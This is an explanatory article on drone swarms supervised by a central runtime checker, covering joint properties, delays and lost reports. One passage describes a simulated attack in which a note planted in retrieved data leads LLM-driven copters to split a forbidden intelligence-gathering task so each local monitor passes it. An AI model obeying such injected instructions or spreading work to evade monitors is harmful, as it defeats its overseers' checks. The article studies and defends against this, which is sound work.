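# Autonomous drone swarms with a central checker of their joint behaviour

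## How a central checker works with drones that decide for themselves

A drone swarm is a group of drones that pursue a common task while each drone chooses its own actions, based on what it senses and what the others send it. Researchers build such swarms for search and rescue, filming, inspection and military reconnaissance. The drones can react without waiting for a distant computer, but the group's behaviour results from many small decisions and nobody has specified it in advance. Some designs therefore add a separate system, the checker, to assess what the drones do together. Whether the checker makes the swarm safer depends a good deal on how it connects to the software that flies the drones.

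### From one drone to a supervised swarm

An autonomous drone senses, decides and acts in a continuous loop. *Design of Autonomous Drones* (Bosio and Mueller, 2026) describes a typical quadcopter, which carries gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure its motion, a GPS receiver, and sometimes cameras or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. A small computer, the flight controller, reads the sensors and keeps correcting the speed of the four motors with fairly simple calculations. Images and laser scans need more computing power, so designers usually add a companion computer. Higher-level software decides where to go. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues wrote such software for a surveillance drone in *SOTER* (2018). One program picks the next place to visit, a planner turns that into a series of waypoints, and another program turns the next waypoint into flight commands every 10 milliseconds.

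A swarm links several of these loops. In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms*, Yin, Ren and colleagues (2025) flew four drones that followed a running person outdoors. Each drone located itself, kept its own map and planned its own path. It used a wireless network to send the others its planned path, updates to its map and its measurements of the runner's position. Each drone merged the measurements itself and planned around the others' paths. The drones spread out around the runner as a result of these separate calculations, without any computer assigning them places.

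Each drone in such a swarm can run local checks on its own actions and data, such as whether it has enough battery to land or whether the path ahead is clear. The central checker tests joint properties, which are harder to check because they are requirements on what the drones do together, such as a limit on how many may be in one zone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of checking, with a monitor on each vehicle, a coordinator for each squad and a monitor for the whole mission. Short reports pass up through these levels, each containing an identifier, a time, the sender's name, one of six kinds of event (such as collecting something, transmitting or entering a zone) and a few details. The mission monitor combines the reports and returns a verdict of violated, not violated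 or unknown. If it finds a violation, it lists the drones that jointly caused it. The short reports need little bandwidth, but the monitor cannot detect a breach that leaves no trace in them.

The checker's output differs between designs. In the system of Kekatos and colleagues, the checker sends its verdict to a human commander and sends no commands to the flight controllers. In other designs, it can order a drone to hover or land, or replace an action the drone has chosen.

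A variant puts part of the supervision on the drones themselves. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety monitor on isolated hardware in every drone. When a motor, the navigation or the radio link fails, the monitor can cap the drone's speed, land it or send it home. It also sends a short health status to the swarm's planning software, which reassigns the drone's tasks to healthy neighbours.

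Figures from Giacomossi and colleagues show why some checks belong on board. Suppose a motor fault on a 10-kilogram drone with six rotors leaves a thrust imbalance of 60 newtons on a half-metre arm. With a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m², the drone starts to roll with an angular acceleration of 60 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 120 radians per second squared. It reaches 30 degrees (0.52 radians), the assumed limit of recovery, after √(2 × 0.52 / 120) seconds, or about 93 milliseconds. Their target of detecting the fault and responding within 100 milliseconds is therefore slightly too slow in this worst case. The 93 milliseconds also leave little time for a round trip to a ground computer over a radio link that may drop messages. The proposal so far consists of analysis and a reliability model, with no flights. This kind of monitor checks one drone at a time, so it can work alongside a checker of joint behaviour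 but cannot replace one.

### Scripted fleets, free swarms and human watchers

A supervised swarm differs from a centrally controlled one, in which a ground computer specifies the exact actions of every drone, as in a light show. In *Drone Swarms*, Vásárhelyi (2026) draws on experience of both, having developed self-organising flocks and then a drone-show company. Central control makes a fleet's movements repeatable in space and time, and so easier to test and certify. In a decentralised swarm, the operator defines only what the drones should achieve, and the drones work out how. A checker leaves those decisions to the drones and steps in, if at all, when the outcome breaks a rule or is about to. The distinction can blur, because a checker that overrode the drones every few seconds would in effect be a central controller.

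Vásárhelyi favours a hybrid that keeps as much central control as possible and adds local decisions only where they clearly help, such as in last-minute collision avoidance. This is nearly the reverse of a supervised swarm, where the drones plan and the central system can veto their plans. The hybrid is a serious alternative. According to Vásárhelyi, real market demand for large decentralised swarms never arrived, while centrally controlled fleets already run to several thousand drones. The case for supervised swarms therefore depends on tasks that nobody can script in advance. Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, makes the military version of that case in the opinion article *Designing for Doctrine*, arguing that drones that need constant input from a central node struggle when communications degrade. But a central checker needs communications too, so it has the least information in the conditions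 that best justify letting drones decide for themselves.

ABC News' *Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm* describes 100 drones over Budapest that planned their paths and avoided each other in real time, with no central control. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) addresses two problems in such swarms: a crashed drone goes silent, and two drones can claim the same position with no central controller to choose between them. Its proposed remedy is a claim that fades unless the drone keeps renewing it. The design leaves collision avoidance to a safety filter rather than the swarm method. This filter changes a flight command as little as possible to keep the motion safe.

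A human operator can also watch the swarm on a screen, but may see a danger without being able to act in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case with a piloted jet. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, following in another aircraft, saw the danger and radioed three times for the student to recover, first at 12,500 feet, but had no way to move the jet's controls. At about the third call, the jet's automatic ground-collision system took over, levelled the wings and pulled up. A swarm operator may well have a command link, but could have just as few seconds to use it, and more aircraft to follow.

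### Where a checker can act

A checker can test the plan before take-off. For a scripted fleet, this covers nearly everything because the paths are fixed. A decentralised swarm's plan contains only a task, an area and a few general settings such as preferred speed, so the checker has to simulate many flights and examine the results.

During flight, the checker can examine each action a drone proposes before the drone carries it out. A checker that works this way, called a shield, blocks or replaces any action after which a stated safety property could no longer be guaranteed. To protect a joint property, the shield needs the proposals of all the drones concerned, and each drone has to wait for its answer. Alternatively, the checker can let the drones act and test the state of the swarm as reports come in. It could use a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with data from the real swarm,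 to predict the swarm's state a short time ahead. The drones then don't have to wait, but harm may already be under way when the checker reports a problem.

Kekatos and colleagues built a console that replays a mission step by step after landing, along with the checker's verdicts. Investigators can use it to trace which drones contributed to a breach, and engineers can use it to fix the rules for the next flight.

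A design can combine several of these points. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested arrangement for an unmanned aircraft that separately checks the stability of the control loop, the guidance commands, the route and the task allocation.

### Reporting, overriding and the Simplex architecture

If a checker only reports, its errors do not move the drones, so Kekatos and colleagues can add theirs to an existing swarm without changing the flight controls. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors used in real drone flights at NASA's Langley Research Center. They warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before the changes happened. The engineers still had to justify putting the monitors on the same vehicle as the flight software. They offered a proof that the monitor code was correct,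 and test evidence that it would not crash or use unbounded time and memory.

When a checker can override the drones, an unnecessary command can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Giacomossi and colleagues put a spurious intervention by their monitor in the same severity class as a missed fault.

Engineers call the overriding approach runtime assurance, which means monitoring an untrusted controller in operation and overriding it when safety requires. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes it as a switch between high-performance and high-assurance control. The untrusted controller normally runs the system, and the switch hands control to a simple, trusted fallback while recovery is still possible. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality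 Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. A fast, unproven program sorts a list, and the result is checked. If it is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct is used instead. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle, with sophisticated control software that should stay within the limits of a simpler controller derived from the 747.

Nobody has to understand the complicated program to check its output. But sorting is an easy example, because a quick check can show for certain whether a list is in order. Questions about a swarm are seldom so easy to answer, and a fallback that is safe for one drone may not be safe for ten. For example, two drones told to land immediately may pick the same spot.

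### One mission, step by step

Kekatos and colleagues simulated a mission that uses every part of this arrangement. They designed it for three drones and a ground vehicle, and in one version ran it with four simulated copters. The order is to observe two sectors, keep out of a restricted zone, and not assemble or transmit a full intelligence profile of a certain facility without approval. On each copter, a large language model, an AI system trained on text, turns the order into structured actions, such as surveying sector B with the camera. Software confirms that each action has a permitted form, and a conventional controller flies it. The local monitor checks the action against the copter's own limits. A report goes to the squad coordinator, which adds a trusted time stamp and forwards it, and the mission monitor updates its verdict. On an ordinary mission, no alarm sounds at any level.

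An attacker then plants a note in the data that one copter retrieves, instructing the copters to divide up the work of gathering information about the facility. One copter collects coordinates, another takes pictures, another records details of communications equipment, and the last maps the access routes. Each action has a permitted form, so none of the four local monitors reports a violation. The mission monitor combines the four reports, detects the forbidden profile and identifies all four copters.

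In tests with real messaging software, the checker's median time from event to verdict was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when the link lost a tenth of the messages and had to resend them. These tests ran on a host computer, not over radio between flying drones. But the checker reaches its verdict only when it receives the report that completes the set, and by then the copters have collected all four pieces. The commander may still have time to stop the transmission. To stop the collection, the system would have needed to check the last copter's proposed action before the copter carried it out, and to have the authority to refuse it.

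### The argument for the double check

A second check can catch mistakes that the drones' own checks miss, but it makes a swarm safer only if five conditions hold.

1. The checker tests the right property. A monitor that looks for the forbidden profile will pass a harmful plan that nobody thought to forbid, a risk that Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge.
2. It has enough evidence. If one of the four reports goes missing, a careless checker finds three harmless pieces and gives a false all-clear, a verdict of "not violated" when a violation has occurred.
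3. It predicts correctly. To prevent harm, and not merely record it, the checker has to work out where the present actions lead, for drones whose next decisions it does not make.
4. It can intervene safely and in time. A correct warning is no use to a drone that has already tipped over, and an intervention on a false alarm, when nothing was wrong, can create a danger of its own.
5. It does not fail when the drones fail. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimate of its own position is sound. If it is not, the untrusted controller and the switch that guards it go wrong together, in a shared-cause failure.

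All five conditions are needed because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Perfect data about the wrong property protects nobody, and neither does a perfect forecast that arrives too late to use. If each condition held on nine dangerous occasions out of ten, independently of the rest, all five would hold on only 59 per cent of them. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the first four conditions might hold on every ordinary day and fail when jamming or a bad position signal throws the drones off course, which is when the swarm needs the checker. A checker that only reviews the record afterwards can do without prediction and speed, but it can only make later flights safer.

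## Which outcomes only a view of the whole swarm can reveal

Designers have to work out which requirements need a central view, since the drones can guarantee some on their own. They also have to define the rest precisely enough for a computer to test, which has proved hard even for a requirement as simple as "stay together".

### Local and joint properties

A drone's record covers everything it does and senses during a mission. Drone 1's record is x₁, drone 2's is x₂, and so on. A local property depends on only one record. For example, "drone 1 keeps its battery above 20 per cent" depends only on x₁, so drone 1 can check it alone. A joint property depends on several records. "No two drones come within five metres of each other" is joint because drone 1's position alone doesn't show whether it is too close to another drone.

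Some requirements mention the whole swarm but can be split into separate rules for each drone, such as "every drone keeps its battery above 20 per cent". The test uses two missions that both met the requirement, and combines one drone's behaviour from the first with the other drones' behaviour from the second. If every such combination also meets the requirement, separate rules for each drone can express it exactly. The battery rule passes this test, but the rule that drones stay at least five metres apart fails, because drone 1 may have flown through a spot in the first mission that drone 2 occupied at the same time into the second.

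Kekatos and colleagues make much the same distinction by asking whether one drone's record is enough to decide if a property holds. Their properties cover the five main kinds of joint property. In the table, t is the present time and W is the length of a time window ending at t.

| Kind | The swarm violates the property when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | number of drones in zone Z at time t > k | Three drones enter a zone meant for two |
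| Sum | e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ > B, where eᵢ is the amount drone i used from t − W to t | The swarm exceeds its budget for radio transmissions |
| Combination | for every piece p in a set P, some drone collected p from t − W to t, without approval | The drones together assemble a forbidden profile of a facility |
| Order | a drone enters Z at t, and nobody authorised entry from t − W to t | A drone enters a sensitive zone before permission arrives |
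| Coverage | for some sector s, no drone observed s from t − W to t | A stretch of river goes unwatched for an hour |

Some rules set how many drones must or may do a task, regardless of which drones do it. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (2018) introduces a formal language for such rules. An inner formula describes a task that a single robot can do, such as surveying an area, and an outer formula requires that "sufficiently many" robots do it, or "not too many". Earlier methods required engineers to give each robot its own task, which is tedious and error-prone when there are many robots.

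The window W is part of the property, and a window that is too short can miss a breach. If the drones collect the four pieces of the forbidden profile S minutes apart, the collection takes 3S minutes, so the checker finds it only if W is at least 3S. With pieces five minutes apart, for example, a ten-minute window never contains all four. Kekatos and colleagues use the whole mission as their window, but an attacker could still spread the collection over several missions.

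Coverage also needs a different kind of proof. Three sightings in a zone meant for two drones prove a violation, and no later report can change that. But a late report can refute the claim that nobody observed sector B. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage separately for this reason. The order rule in the table has the same weakness, and so does the combination rule, because a late report of an approval would overturn the verdict.

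### When local rules are enough

Local rules guarantee a joint property if the property holds however the drones behave within those rules. The simplest case is a set of drones that each stay in their own cell of air, with gaps between the cells. Suppose the drones must keep three metres apart and each may misjudge its position by up to two metres. Gaps of seven metres are enough, since two drones that each stray two metres towards the other are still three metres apart. Each drone compares its own position with its own boundary, so it doesn't need to send or receive reports. A central check of separation would only be a back-up in case a drone's boundary check failed.

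Database engineers have studied the same problem, because servers holding copies of a database also have to make decisions without waiting for each other. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, proved exactly when this is safe. In their model, the copies start out identical and satisfy a rule, then each changes independently while still satisfying it. If merging the copies always produces a result that satisfies the rule, the servers can work without coordination. Otherwise, no design can guarantee the rule unless the servers coordinate, sometimes refuse to act, or never merge their data.

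One of their examples is a payroll in which every employee needs a different number. If two servers may each pick any free number, one can give 5 to Stan while the other gives 5 to Mary. Giving each server its own range of numbers prevents this, and the ranges serve the same purpose as the cells of air. Another of their rules is that a database must always contain at least one user. Two servers that each delete a different user can break this rule, even though each deletion looked safe on its own server. Similarly, two drones on watch can leave their post empty if each detects that the other is still there and leaves to recharge.

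In a standard benchmark for order-processing databases, Bailis and colleagues found that ten of the twelve rules needed no coordination. The proportion for drones may be quite different, and a collision can't be repaired afterwards the way differing copies of a database can be merged. But rules for drones can be tested the same way, by checking whether two decisions that are each acceptable alone can break the rule together.

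Besides keeping drones in separate boxes, local rules can sometimes secure a property of the whole swarm without anyone watching all of it. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) gives rules for robots that do not communicate and sense only their near neighbours, and proves that a swarm following them never separates and its members never collide. The proof treats the robots' possible observations and actions as a limited set of discrete options, which real flight only approximates.

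### Sharing a budget

Suppose three drones share a budget of 900 units, perhaps of radio transmissions, which the swarm limits to be harder to detect. The designers give each drone a fixed limit of 300. If all three obey, the total cannot exceed 900, and nobody has to add it up. But if drone 1 needs 500 units and the others need 100 each, drone 1 has to stop at 300, even though the total would be only 700.

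Fixed limits can rule out most of the safe combinations. If every combination of demands counts equally, the safe ones for three drones fill a volume of 900³/6, and the fixed limits allow only 300³, or two-ninths of it. No other fixed split allows a larger share. For ten drones the share falls to 10!/10¹⁰, about 0.04 per cent. Real demands are not spread so evenly, so the practical loss may be much smaller.

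A central checker that knows all three demands can let drone 1 use its 500 units. When designers can divide a budget, the fixed limits already provide safety, so the checker adds only flexibility.

Drones can get much of this flexibility without a central checker. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives the example of two air bases that must keep at least 100 aircraft between them. Each has 80 aircraft and a minimum of 50, so each can send away 30 without asking the other. A base with aircraft to spare can raise its own minimum at any time, because this cannot bring the total below 100. It then tells the other base, which lowers its minimum by the same amount. If the message is lost, the second base keeps a higher minimum than it needs, but the two bases still have at least 100 aircraft between them.

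The three drones can do the same with upper limits, using a simple contract. Drones 2 and 3 each reduce their limit to 200 and message drone 1, which raises its own to 500. If one message is lost, drone 1 raises its limit only to 400, and the swarm stays within budget. Mazumdar and Chrysanthis use "localization" for the general method of rewriting a shared constraint as local ones and adjusting them over time. A central checker can still find spare capacity faster than drones that have to query each other in turn, and it can catch a drone that exceeds its limit.

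In an experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, only the central monitor caught some of the attacks, but tighter local limits would have caught them too. Each drone had a limit of 500 bytes, and the swarm had a budget of 900. An attack that sent 1,200 bytes through two drones needed 600 from each, so the local checks caught it. When three, four or six drones shared the 1,200 bytes equally, every local check passed and only the central monitor found the breach. The local limits were too loose to protect the budget, since two drones at their limits would send 1,000 bytes. With N drones and a limit of 900/N bytes each, a local check would have caught every version of the attack, because at least one drone would have had to send 1,200/N bytes or more.

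In another of their tests, with 400 simulated missions, a single drone's measurement predicted a breach of the budget no better than chance. This is a good reason not to rely on one drone to estimate the total, though a drone can keep to its share without knowing the total.

### Which properties resist division

Strict enough local rules can guarantee almost any joint property, as long as nothing goes wrong. At the extreme, designers can script every movement, as in a light show, and check the script beforehand. The important questions are how much freedom the rules take away from the drones and whether the rules still work after a drone fails.

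The designers can enforce a limit of two drones per zone by issuing two permits, which drones pass on when they leave. If the authorisation reaches the drone that wants to enter, that drone can check the order rule from its own messages. To prevent the forbidden profile, the designers could ban all drones from collecting one of the four pieces. But a ban on pictures of the facility would also block pictures that the swarm may need for a harmless purpose. The central checker would allow any three pieces and stop only the fourth.

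Coverage is harder to divide among the drones because it requires some drone to act. The designers can assign each drone a sector, and the whole area is covered if every drone does its job. But if one crashes, its sector can go unwatched even though the others all follow their rules. A neighbouring drone may take over, but the swarm then needs rules for which drone replaces which, and information about which are still flying.

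Requiring exact equality causes a different problem. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina point out that if two places must always hold matching values, both must change at once, which takes a lot of communication. They suggest allowing a small difference where the application can tolerate one. A swarm that must always have exactly one radio relay cannot allow any difference. During a handover, it risks having two relays or none unless both drones switch together.

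Properties of the swarm's arrangement, such as whether its radio network is connected, are the hardest to divide among the drones. Unlike a budget, connectivity can't be split into shares, because the importance of each link depends on where the other drones are. The link between two drones may be unimportant in one arrangement and the only connection between two parts of the swarm in another. Local rules can protect such a property, as the pattern-forming robots show, but the designers have to prove that they do.

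### Faults that emerge from correct behaviour

Engineers call behaviour that results from the drones' interactions emergent, and it can include faults. In a deadlock, two drones meet at a narrow passage and each hovers to let the other through. In an oscillation, both repeatedly dodge left, then right. Crowding occurs when many drones separately choose the same spot. A swarm can also split in two while every drone stays close to its neighbours. All the local checks may still pass, because hovering, dodging and staying near a neighbour are each safe for the individual drone.

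To test for such faults, a checker needs an exact statement of what should happen instead. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) made an early attempt to write such statements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. They proposed to describe each robot in this logic, combine the descriptions into a description of the whole swarm, state the behaviour they wanted from the swarm, and try to prove that this behaviour follows from the combined description.

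Their example was a simple method for keeping robots together by radio. Each robot moves forward and regularly announces its presence. If it hears too few neighbours, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse into a clump. Winfield and colleagues wrote two formulas for the desired result, in which □ means "always" and ◊ means "eventually":

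- □◊ (every robot has at least one neighbour in range)
- ◊□ (every robot has at least k neighbours in range)

The first requires moments of full contact to keep recurring forever. The second requires every robot to have k neighbours from some moment on. Neither guarantees that the swarm stays together. With k = 2, for example, six robots can meet the second requirement by forming two groups of three, a kilometre apart, in which every robot has two neighbours. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that their method can actually split a swarm in this way.

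Counting each robot's neighbours is not enough to show that the swarm is connected. A better formula requires that, however the swarm is divided into two groups, some robot in one group is in range of some robot in the other. A central checker that knows all the positions can test this easily by starting with any robot, marking every robot that robot can reach directly or through others, and looking for any left unmarked.

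Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then examined the method with a model checker, a program that explores every possible course of events in a simplified model. They placed two or three robots on a small grid whose opposite edges join, and checked whether each robot would always regain contact eventually. Two robots moving in step always did. With three, the model checker found a counterexample in which two robots travel north, one behind the other, while the third sets off south. The third loses contact after one step and turns round to follow, but it never catches up because it moves at the same speed as the others. The leading pair are still neighbours, so their programs don't make them wait.

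Neither a longer radio range nor requiring two neighbours instead of one solved the problem. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced the failures in a separate simulation. But the formula they tested does not rule out a pair of robots that part and rejoin for ever, and they note that it would also accept a swarm of four or more that broke into two lasting groups.

The result also depended on assumptions about timing. When the robots in the model moved one at a time, even two robots could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues judged these failures unrealistic because real robots check their connections several times per step and so react at almost the same time. They therefore relied on the version in which the robots move simultaneously.

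Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as robots are added. On an 8 × 8 grid, a robot can be in any of 64 squares, face four ways and be in one of two modes, which makes 512 possible states. Three robots have about 134 million joint states, or 2.8 billion under one of the schemes, where the model must also record whose turn it is. A fourth robot would multiply either figure by at least 512. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), a related approach that closely modelled the robots' real controllers was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

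Other researchers try to prove that a property holds for any number of agents. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a procedure for checking rules such as "there are never two agents in the restricted area". *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) looks for a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking a swarm of that size shows whether the property holds for all larger swarms. But a cutoff may not exist, and no program can solve the problem in general.

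A checker in operation has an easier task because it needs to evaluate the formula only on the current flight. *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) distinguishes this monitoring of a single finite execution from verifying all possible executions. A thousand drones may have too many possible flights to explore, but a computer can still test whether their network is currently connected.

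For this purpose, the formulas need a deadline, such as "no drone stays out of contact for more than 30 seconds". Without one, a drone that has been alone for an hour has not yet violated "every drone eventually regains contact", because it may still reconnect. Detecting a deadlock also requires a time limit to distinguish it from ordinary waiting. A short deadline causes false alarms on every wide turn, but with a long one, the drone may be out of reach before the checker reacts.

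### The harm nobody wrote down

Even a precise formula covers only the harm its author had in mind. Kekatos and colleagues add that the budget may be too high. Bailis and colleagues advise database users who cannot be sure their list of rules is complete to choose a more cautious method, such as making transactions behave as if they ran one after another. The equivalent for a swarm would be to script more of the flight or let fewer drones act at once, which gives up some of the freedom that justified using a swarm.

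Rules about individual drones' tasks are especially likely to leave gaps in what the swarm covers. *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, by Cullen, Karafili and colleagues, describes four drones that watch seven sites during a flood. A drone takes orders only from its lead drone, but may also accept a request from a person in an emergency. In the paper's scenario, one drone hears a distress call from the crew of a crashed aircraft and leaves to search for them, and the lead drone reassigns its sites. Suppose instead that three drones hear the call and leave. Each has permission, so a checker that tests only permissions would pass this outcome, even though the remaining drone cannot watch all seven sites. To find the problem, the checker would need a rule that every site must be watched.

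Rules can also be too strict. Kekatos and colleagues tried their monitors on seven legitimate missions that resembled attacks, including an authorised collection of the full profile and one that stopped after three pieces. The tests led them to change one rule to allow a previously forbidden targeting sequence when a commander has authorised it. The final monitors raised no false alarms. Such tests are good at exposing rules that are too strict, but missing rules are harder to find because nobody knows which test would expose them.

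One remedy is to work backwards from the possible harm. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could hurt people or damage property, such as a mid-air collision or a crash into a crowd. They then derive invariants, which are rules that must hold at every moment whatever the task. The engineers do not have to foresee why two drones might collide, because the rule "No two drones come within five metres" applies whether the cause is a planning error, a gust or a malicious instruction. A task rule such as "drone 2 surveys sector B" would miss most of these cases.

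This argument is strong for physical harm, because a drone can hurt someone in only so many ways, and most of them involve positions and speeds that the drones already measure. But broad invariants can also block useful work. "No more than three drones within 100 metres of any building" would prevent crowding over a school, but it would also stop four drones from inspecting a tower block. An invariant must also concern something that the drones report, and the drones in Kekatos and colleagues' system don't report noise over a hospital.

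The method also cannot identify a harm that the engineers did not list. When the drones of Kekatos and colleagues divided a forbidden task among themselves, they could have assembled the profile while keeping a safe distance from each other, with full batteries and in permitted airspace. A checker that tested only physical invariants would have passed the mission. To catch it, someone had to decide beforehand that four observations of one facility, each permitted on its own, were harmful together.

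## What the checker can conclude when reports are late, lost or false

A checker with the right rules can still reach a wrong verdict, because it relies only on the drones' reports. Radio links delay some reports and lose others, attackers can jam the links, and a faulty or compromised drone can send false reports. Delays matter most for rules about distance, because the drones keep moving while their reports travel. Missing and false reports can make the checker's verdict unreliable for almost any rule.

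### How much distance a late report uses up

When two drones fly towards each other at 10 m/s each, the gap between them closes at 20 m/s. If the checker's data are half a second old, the drones are 10 metres closer than it calculates. An alarm set for a calculated distance of 10 metres would then go off only as the drones collided.

The necessary margin follows from the worst case. Let D be the smallest permitted distance, v the highest closing speed, α the greatest age of the data, and e₁ and e₂ the largest errors in the two reported positions. The true distance can be less than the calculated one by up to vα + e₁ + e₂, so the checker can rule out a breach only if

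calculated distance ≥ D + vα + e₁ + e₂

Suppose two drones must stay five metres apart, each flies at up to 10 m/s, and their reports are half a second old. They could have moved 10 metres closer since reporting, and each may misjudge its position by two metres. Their reported positions must therefore be at least 5 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 19 metres apart for the checker to conclude that they are far enough apart now. To keep them apart, the checker must also allow for the time its command takes to arrive and for braking. If the command takes another half-second, that adds 10 metres, and drones that brake at 5 m/s² need 10 metres each to stop, which brings the total to 49 metres.

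Quan, Fu and Cai (2021), in *How Far Two UAVs Should Be subject to Communication Uncertainties*, derived a similar margin for a drone that receives an obstacle's position by radio. Their allowance for communication and position errors is

v(τ + θT/(1 − θ)) + b₁ + b₂

where v is the obstacle's speed, τ the longest delay, T the interval between messages, θ the share of messages lost, and b₁ and b₂ the position errors. In one of their simulations, the obstacle moved at 5 m/s. A delay of one second, a loss rate of 10 per cent and position errors totalling four metres raised the drone's required safety radius from 5.3 to 14.3 metres. The term for lost messages represents an average, however, and an unlucky run of losses can last much longer.

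This formula includes only the obstacle's speed because the drone gets its own position almost at once. A central checker receives both positions late, so it has to include both speeds. It therefore has worse information for avoiding collisions than the drones do.

The delay a swarm can tolerate depends heavily on how the drones are flying. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes simulations with 150 drones. Raising the delay from one second to five reduced the success rate only from about 96 per cent to just above 92 in two scenarios, but reduced it much more in a third, where the drones had less time to react. In *RVC-NMPC* (2025), which simulated four fast, agile drones, the method tolerated delays of up to 50 milliseconds. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026), on scheduling drones' messages over a 5G network, adds that equally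 old data can carry different risks, depending on how close the neighbouring drones are and how many people are below. A checker with limited bandwidth should therefore get fresh reports from close pairs first.

### More drones, older reports

Adding drones to a shared radio channel makes the reports older. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones that take turns to transmit, each for five milliseconds. With 100 drones, a full cycle takes half a second, so a drone's last report is half a second old just before its next turn. Each drone had a safety filter that used these reports to keep it away from its neighbours.

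The drones had to pass through a gap 2.3 metres wide. When the researchers varied the length of the cycle, no drone collided in 250 runs with cycles of up to 125 milliseconds. At 250 milliseconds, 7 per cent of the drones collided in swarms of 25, 48 per cent in swarms of 50 and 95 per cent in swarms of 100. With the same measurement errors but no delay, no drones collided, so the late data caused the collisions. The simple formula roughly predicts the cycle length at which collisions start. The filter left a margin of 0.40 metres, and the first drones to collide were approaching each other at 4.0 to 5.1 m/s, which uses up the margin in 78 to 100 milliseconds. The observed limit was a little higher, partly because reports are on average only half a cycle old.

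Raising the filter's target separation from 0.7 metres to between 0.9 and 1.3 metres increased the share of drones that collided in the 50-drone swarm from 48 per cent to between 63 and 72 per cent. The drones crowded at the gap had no room to spread out, so the filter had to relax its limits more often. Estimating each neighbour's current position by fitting a straight line through its last four reports worked better. This cut the share that collided in the same swarm to 3 per cent, though 83 per cent still collided with 100 drones and a half-second cycle.

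Old data did much less harm to the drones' estimates of how crowded their surroundings were. These estimates became noisier but were only about 3 per cent too low inside crowds, because a crowd that moves together keeps roughly the same density. A checker could therefore enforce a rule about average crowding even when its data is too old to enforce a rule about the distance between two drones.

Real radios deliver messages less reliably than simulated ones. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights of eight drones with small, low-power radios. Messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average and up to 2.8 seconds, and about 40 per cent never arrived. The researchers had found a centralised approach too unreliable with such radios, so they had the drones do the checking. Every half-second,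 each drone calculates and broadcasts a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. Because the box covers future positions, it is still useful when it arrives a second late.

The drones detected all 140 collisions that the researchers tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds ahead. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost and losses are independent, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. But five messages sent at half-second intervals span two seconds, and if the fifth took the worst-case 2.8 seconds to arrive, the four seconds would already have run out. Losses caused by a jammer would also not be independent. In this design, a drone that receives no message carries on as if the way were clear.

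A drone can instead wait before acting on a new plan. In *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023), each drone announces its new path but keeps to its old one for a short time, in case another drone has already sent a conflicting path that hasn't arrived yet. This method found collision-free paths in every trial, compared with 83 per cent for the next best method of its type. But the wait must be at least as long as the longest delay, which designers can't know in advance if an attacker controls the delay.

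### Lost reports and the verdict "unknown"

Treating a missing report as a sign that nothing is wrong is especially dangerous for a checker of joint properties, because an attacker would jam exactly the reports that reveal a violation. Kekatos and colleagues designed their system of platform, squad and mission monitors around this problem. The system gives each mission property a verdict of "violated", "not violated" or "unknown", and also grades the evidence as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. The grade can be no better than that of the worst evidence from any drone on which the verdict depends.

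If the reports that arrived prove a violation, the checker keeps that verdict even when other reports are missing. If they show no violation but the evidence is not sound, the checker changes its verdict from "not violated" to "unknown".

The checker therefore has to detect missing reports. The squad coordinator numbers each vehicle's reports, so if reports 7 and 9 reach the mission monitor, it can infer that report 8 exists but has not arrived. Numbering doesn't help when a vehicle stops reporting altogether, because no later number reveals the gap. So the mission monitor also uses a clock that ticks once a second, and flags any vehicle that has not reported for too long. The clock runs separately from the vehicles, because an attacker who jammed a vehicle would also jam any clock signal that came from it.

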